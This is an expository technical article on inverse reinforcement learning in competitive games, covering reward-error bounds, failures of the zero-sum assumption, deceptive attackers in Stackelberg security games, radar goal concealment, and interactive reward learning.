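If an inferred reward $\hat R$ is close to the true reward $R$ everywhere, the policies it produces are hard to exploit. Suppose the two differ by at most $\delta$ in every state, or for every state and pair of actions if the reward depends on actions. For any pair of policies, the discounted totals then differ by at most

$$\delta+\gamma\delta+\gamma^2\delta+\dots=\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

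Let $(\hat f,\hat g)$ now be an equilibrium under $\hat R$. No opponent of $\hat g$ can win more than $v^*(\hat R)$ under the inferred reward, so none can win more than $v^*(\hat R)+\delta/(1-\gamma)$ under the true one. By the same argument, $\hat f$ guarantees at least $v^*(\hat R)-\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting gives

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat f,\hat g;R)\le\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

which is $20\delta$ when $\gamma=0.9$. If the computed policies are only approximately an equilibrium, their Nash gap under $\hat R$ adds to this bound.

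The constant cannot be improved in general. Suppose the players repeat a one-state game with two actions each, and the inferred payoffs are all zero. Every pair of policies is an equilibrium of the inferred game, including always playing (Top, Left). If the true payoffs are $\delta$ for (Bottom, Left), $-\delta$ for (Top, Right), and zero otherwise, each player can gain $\delta$ per step by deviating from (Top, Left), so the Nash gap is exactly $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

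The bound can also be far too pessimistic. A reward that adds 5 to the true reward in every state has the same equilibria, but $\delta=5$ gives a bound of 100. The observer can therefore measure $\delta$ after removing any difference due to a constant or potential shaping.

A small average error over the recorded states is not enough. If the reward depends only on the state and the average error is $\eta$, the same derivation gives

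$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat f,\hat g;R)\le\frac{2K\eta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $K$ is the largest ratio between how often a player deviating against $\hat f$ or $\hat g$ would reach a state and how often the data contain it. This is the concentrability problem again, with errors in the reward instead of errors in the policy. With $\eta=0.01$, $K=50$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 10. If a deviating player can reach an unrecorded state, $K$ is infinite and the average error guarantees nothing.

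For unrecorded states, the data alone provide no useful $\delta$ either. The original and swapped payoffs in the three-state game differ by 13 when the players choose Right. Both fit the same demonstrations, so any estimate is wrong by at least 6.5 for one of them. Replacing the −12 payoff with a larger loss can make this error as large as we like. Even if we know that rewards lie between −1 and 1, an estimate of an unrecorded reward could be wrong by 2. The resulting bound of 40 on the Nash gap is useless because the gap cannot exceed 20.

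An assumption about the form of the reward can supply the missing $\delta$. In the chasing game, suppose the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the distance between the more isolated prey and its nearest predator. That distance has nine possible values, from 0 to 8, so there are nine unknown rewards instead of 390,625. If the assumption is correct and the demonstrations determine all nine accurately, the observer also knows the reward in every unrecorded state. But if the prey also earned a bonus of 1 in some unrecorded corner positions, the estimate could fit every recorded state perfectly and still have an error of 1 in those corners, which allows a Nash gap of up to 20. A neural network like Wang and Klabjan's also extends the reward to new positions, but with no stated limit on the error there.

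## What changes when the observer is one of the players?

A player in a zero-sum game who knows their own reward also knows the opponent's, because one is the negative of the other. If a museum loses 3 whenever a thief succeeds, the thief gains 3. Reward inference is therefore mainly useful to outsiders, such as the observer of Wang and Klabjan's chasing game, and to players who join without knowing the rewards, such as the newcomers in Lin and colleagues' soccer game. A player who knows their own reward needs it only if the game may not be exactly zero-sum.

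Some proposed applications may not be zero-sum. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* develops its method for zero-sum games but suggests using it to study pricing algorithms, which can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit coordination. Both sellers gain from those prices, so the game between them can't be zero-sum. The paper also gives the example of a freight network in which one operator minimises transport costs and the other maximises profit from traffic on its own routes.

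### When the zero-sum assumption is false

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of what can go wrong. A defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from A and 1 from B. Each cell gives the attacker's payoff first.

| Real payoffs | Guard at A | Guard at B |
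|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| Attack B | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both sides choose simultaneously and play the Nash equilibrium. The guard is at A 75% of the time, which makes the two targets equally attractive to the attacker. The attacker chooses each target half the time, so the defender does equally well with either guard position.

An outside observer who sees these proportions and assumes a zero-sum game can find payoffs that fit them perfectly. If guarding a target hurts the attacker, and the payoffs run from 0 to 3, only the following payoffs fit.

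| Inferred payoffs to the attacker | Guard at A | Guard at B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 3 |
| Attack B | 2 | 0 |

According to this table, a success is worth 2 more than a failure at either target, and the attacker also gets 1 for attacking A even if the attack fails. Both claims are false because the observer used a single set of payoffs to explain both players' behavior. The attacker's even split reflects the defender's equal stakes, and the guard's 75% reflects the attacker's unequal stakes.

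The error matters when the guard's strategy changes. Suppose the guard now covers A 60% of the time and never covers B. The real attacker expects $0.4\times3=1.2$ from A and 1 from B, so A is the better target. Using the inferred payoffs, the observer would calculate 1.8 for A and 2 for B, and so predict an attack on B.

The observer could have noticed a problem by assuming in advance that failed attacks are worth nothing. The guard's proportions then imply that A is worth three times as much as B, while the attacker's imply that they are worth the same. In a zero-sum game, both can be true only if A and B are worth nothing. But this doesn't prove that the game isn't zero-sum, because the attacker may be making mistakes. If A were worth 3 to both sides and B were worth 1, an equilibrium attacker would choose A only 25% of the time. An attacker who chose A half the time would produce the observed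 record, with a Nash gap of 0.25. An observer who allowed for mistakes of that size would accept the zero-sum explanation.

The defender can better test the assumption because they can change what the attacker faces. Suppose the attacker can learn how often each target is guarded before choosing one, and the defender moves from an even split to guarding A 60% of the time and B 40%. An attacker who only wanted to hurt the defender would now choose B, where an attack succeeds 60% of the time, while the real attacker would still choose A. The experiment raises the defender's expected loss by at most 0.1 per attack, but it works only if the attacker responds honestly.

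### Playing safely and exploiting mistakes

In a zero-sum game, a player who knows only the reward can secure the game value by computing an equilibrium policy and using it against any opponent. Errors in an inferred reward weaken this guarantee. To win more than the game value, the player usually has to know which mistakes the opponent makes. The methods for imperfect players try to recover the reward despite those mistakes, so a player who wants to exploit them has to model them separately.

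An equilibrium player profits from some mistakes, such as forfeiting in rock-paper-scissors, without modelling the opponent. But to profit from an opponent who shows heads 60% of the time in matching pennies, the maximising player has to show heads more than half the time, which creates a bias that the opponent can exploit.

| Player shows heads | Average win if the bias continues | Average result if the opponent switches to tails |
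|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| 75% | 0.10 | −0.5 |
| 100% | 0.20 | −1 |

The possible loss is always five times the possible gain, so exploiting the bias yields a gain on average only if the chance that the opponent has switched is below one in six.

An opponent can also fake the bias without lowering its expected payoff while the player mixes evenly. It could show heads 60% of the time for a hundred rounds, wait for the player to start showing heads every time, and then win 1 per round by showing tails. A long record makes the estimate of past frequencies more precise, but it doesn't show whether the opponent will keep to them.

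### Attackers who misrepresent their goals

Researchers have studied this kind of deception most closely in Stackelberg security games. In these games, a defender commits to a randomised allocation of guards, and the attacker observes the probabilities before choosing a target. According to Gan and colleagues, Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service use scheduling systems based on such models. The payoffs need not be zero-sum, so the defender benefits from knowing what the attacker wants. The defender can learn this by trying different allocations and watching which targets the attacker chooses.

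An attacker who knows that the other player is learning from their behavior can act as if they had different goals. In the two-target game, the attacker does best by behaving as if A were worth no more than B.

| Apparent value of A to the attacker | Guard at A | Attacker's real payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the truth) | 75% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.50 | −0.50 |

In both cases the attacker ends up attacking A, but the lie doubles the attacker's payoff and the defender's loss. Since the attacker always acts consistently with the false payoffs, the defender can't tell this attacker from one who really has them.

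The false payoffs make the game look zero-sum for a general reason. Gan and colleagues proved that in these games an attacker can always do best by leading the defender to adopt a maximin strategy, the allocation that minimises the worst possible loss. The defender could have computed that strategy without learning anything about the attacker. If that strategy guards every target some of the time but none all of the time, the attacker can do best by pretending that its interests are exactly opposed to the defender's.

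Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, proved the same main result and explained the intuition. The attacked target must be at least as good for the defender as any other guarded target, because otherwise the defender would move some protection from that target to the attacked one. The attacker wants the attacked target to have as little protection as possible, which makes the attack as bad for the defender as the first condition allows. The maximin strategy is the one that meets both requirements.

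In the three-target example, an honest attacker faces a defender who spends a third of the time at each target. The attacker chooses the third target and earns 1/3. By lying, the attacker can shift the defender to the first two targets and earn 1 at the unprotected third. In the best lie, the false payoffs are exactly opposed to the defender's only at the first two targets, because the attacker has to exaggerate the value of the third to make attacking it look rational.

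Nguyen and Xu also show that an attacker whose interests really are opposed to the defender's gains nothing by lying, because the defender would play the maximin strategy anyway. So a defender who sees apparently zero-sum behaviour could be facing either an honest opponent or a deceptive one with other goals.

Outside security games, pretending that the game is zero-sum may not be the follower's best lie. Suppose two people are planning an evening out, and the leader prefers opera while the follower prefers basketball. Each gets 2 if they go together to their own favourite, 1 if they go together to the other's, and nothing if they separate. If the follower is honest, the leader chooses opera and the follower gets 1. Pretending that the game is zero-sum would earn the follower 4/3. Pretending to prefer basketball whatever the leader does would earn the follower 2, because the leader would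 then choose basketball. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) proves that a follower can compute an optimal set of false payoffs in polynomial time in any Stackelberg game.

These models assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence indefinitely, and they ignore what the attacker gives up while the defender is still learning. Both simplifications are more plausible for someone who plans many attacks than for someone who plans one.

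### How a defender can discourage lying

In the two-target game, the defender could respond to apparently zero-sum behaviour by guarding A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker who wants to keep appearing zero-sum must then attack B, which earns 0.51, less than the 0.75 from playing honestly.

This change doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the attacker could still earn about 1.43 by behaving as if A were worth 1.1 instead of 1. Reducing the protection of B by one percentage point after every possible report would also hurt the defender when the attacker is honest. The guard would cover A 75% of the time and B 24%, so the attacker would switch to B and the defender would lose 0.76 instead of 0.25.

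Gan and colleagues therefore optimise the defender's whole policy, which specifies a response to every set of payoffs the attacker might appear to have. They first shift the payoffs so that none is negative, then calculate the ratio of the defender's payoff to what it would have been against an honest attacker. A policy's score is the lowest ratio over all types of attacker. The absolute worst-case payoff would be a poor measure because no policy can do better than maximin against an attacker whose interests really are opposed to the defender's, so improvements against other attackers would not affect the score.

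If the defender can list all possible types of attacker, an algorithm finds the best policy in polynomial time. Under this policy, every type does best by being honest. For longer or unknown lists, Gan and colleagues propose a heuristic based on quantal response. When several targets are equally attractive to the apparent attacker, the defender can steer the attacker to one of them by slightly reducing its protection. The heuristic picks this target at random, with higher probabilities for targets where an attack does less harm. The choice among tied targets often matters to a dishonest attacker, though not to an honest one.

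In tests on random games, for example with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 types of attacker, the defender lost little by ignoring deception when all the types were random. The loss was much larger when the types also included an attacker with interests exactly opposed to the defender's, because the other types had an incentive to imitate that one. The best policy tested sometimes recovered nearly all of the loss. The defender's beliefs about which goals are plausible therefore determine which lies an attacker can tell, so a defender who can rule out exactly opposed interests has less to fear from deception.

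### Hiding a goal from an inverse learner

A player may also want to hide a goal without pretending to have a particular different one. Vikram Krishnamurthy, an engineer at Cornell University, and his colleagues study this problem for radars that adapt to what they observe. The observer is the radar's target, such as a drone, which manoeuvres in different ways and records how the radar responds.

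Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, borrows the observer's method from economics. Suppose a shopper with a budget of 1 faces prices $\alpha_k$ on occasion $k$ and buys quantities $\beta_k$. Afriat's theorem states that the purchases are consistent with maximising some utility function in which more is always better if and only if there are numbers $\phi_k$ and $\lambda_k>0$ such that

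$$\phi_s-\phi_k-\lambda_k\,\alpha_k^{\top}(\beta_s-\beta_k)\le0\quad\text{for every }k\text{ and }s.$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the utility of the $k$th purchase. For the radar, the drone's manoeuvres correspond to prices and the radar's settings correspond to purchases. If the inequalities have a solution, the observer can construct a set of utility functions that explain the behaviour. Otherwise, the radar isn't maximising any fixed utility of this kind. Most IRL methods skip this test and assume that the expert has a goal.

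Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, show how the radar can make its true utility $U$ look like a poor explanation. Let $M(\beta)$ be the margin by which $U$ passes the observer's test when the radar's responses are $\beta$, and let $\beta^*$ be the best responses. The radar solves

$$\min_{\beta}\;\sum_k\big[U(\beta^*_k)-U(\beta_k)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(\beta)\le(1-\eta)\,M(\beta^*).$$

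The radar minimises the performance it gives up. Setting $\eta=0$ means no concealment, and $\eta=1$ removes the whole margin. If the observer's measurements are noisy, the radar instead tries to make a statistical test falsely indicate that the radar isn't maximising anything. In simulations, small losses of performance largely hid the radar's strategy.

When $\eta$ is below 1, however, the true utility still passes the test, so it remains in the observer's feasible set. The method mainly deceives an observer who follows Ng and Russell's preference for decisive-looking behaviour and picks the candidate with the largest margin. An observer who kept the whole set would still have the true utility in it, and one who expected concealment could pay more attention to candidates near the edge. Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the observer doesn't know about the concealment. They considered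 modelling the interaction as a game but left this for future work, partly because such a game may have no unique equilibrium in which neither side randomises.

A companion paper, *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), shows how a player can hide a limit on its resources instead of its utility. It also bounds the probability that concealment fails when the player has noisy information about the utility that the observer's probes create. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) studies concealment over many steps, where the player must balance privacy against reward. One method it examines produced widely varying rewards, which shows that this balance can be hard to control.

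In a zero-sum game, this kind of concealment doesn't always lower a player's expected payoff. In matching pennies, for example, a player can favour heads against an equilibrium opponent without doing any worse on average, yet this misleads an outside observer who assumes equilibrium play. The opponent already knows the reward, so it isn't misled.

### Learning while playing

An observer who plays against the person they are studying also affects the data. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who receives their own reward during play but doesn't know the other player's. The two rewards can have any relationship, whereas earlier interactive methods assumed they were identical or exact opposites.

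The method has an inner and an outer loop:

1. The learner plays against the expert, using a policy computed from the current reward estimates for both players.
2. The inner loop adjusts the estimate of the expert's reward to make the expert's recorded behaviour more probable.
3. The outer loop adjusts the reward parameters used for the learner, so that the resulting policies earn more of the learner's actual reward.
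4. The learner plays again with the new policy, which produces new data.

The outer loop accounts for how changes in the learner's behaviour affect what the inner loop infers. Calculating this effect exactly takes a lot of computation, so Mao and colleagues estimate it by shifting all the parameters slightly at once, first in one direction and then in the opposite direction, and comparing the results. They prove that the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ outer steps. The search therefore approaches a stationary point, but this doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward is correct.

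One of the four tests is a simulated cyberattack on a network of eight machines. At each step, the attacker tries to spread along one of ten connections and the defender blocks one. Each newly compromised machine raises the attacker's reward and lowers the defender's, but both also lose some reward for the connections they choose, so the game isn't exactly zero-sum. The players are also imperfect, taking their second-best action 40% of the time. The table gives the defender's total reward, averaged over ten runs.

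| What the defender learns from | Defender's reward |
|---|---|
| Both true rewards, given in advance | −16.96 |
| Demonstrations by both sides under their true rewards | −17.08 |
| Interaction, with Mao and colleagues' method | −17.38 |
| Demonstrations based on the defender's initial reward estimate | −20.13 |
| Interaction, assuming that both sides share a reward | −21.68 |

The interactive method nearly matches the two methods that have more information. The fourth row suggests that continuing to collect data helps because the attacker's responses to an early version of the defender may be a poor guide to later play. The interactive method's results varied a lot, though, with a standard deviation of 3.59.

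A more serious limitation of the evaluation is that the defender faces the attacker that the method inferred, not the real one. Mao and colleagues compute policies for both sides from the inferred rewards, let those policies play each other, and use the true rewards only to keep score. If the inferred opponent is incompetent, the learner's score can be too high. In another test, two agents try to keep an adversary away from a target. Agents that knew both true rewards scored 5.03, which was supposed to be the best achievable result, but a method that modelled the interaction badly scored 13.09. Playing the learned policy against the original expert would be a better test.

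The method also assumes that the expert always acts on their true reward. An attacker like the one in the two-target game would violate that assumption, and the learner would infer the false payoffs. A learner who interacts with an opponent can set up situations that reveal the opponent's reward, but the opponent then has a reason to respond misleadingly.

The attacker in the network test is simulated, but some researchers have modelled real opponents. Nguyen and Xu cite two 2017 studies of wildlife poaching, one that forecasts attacks from real poaching data and another that tested its predictions in a controlled field trial. Such a trial shows whether a model predicts where poachers will strike, but not whether a reward inferred from the same data would be correct. Rangers who use the forecasts to move their patrols change the conditions that produced the data, and poachers who notice may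 start choosing targets to mislead the rangers.
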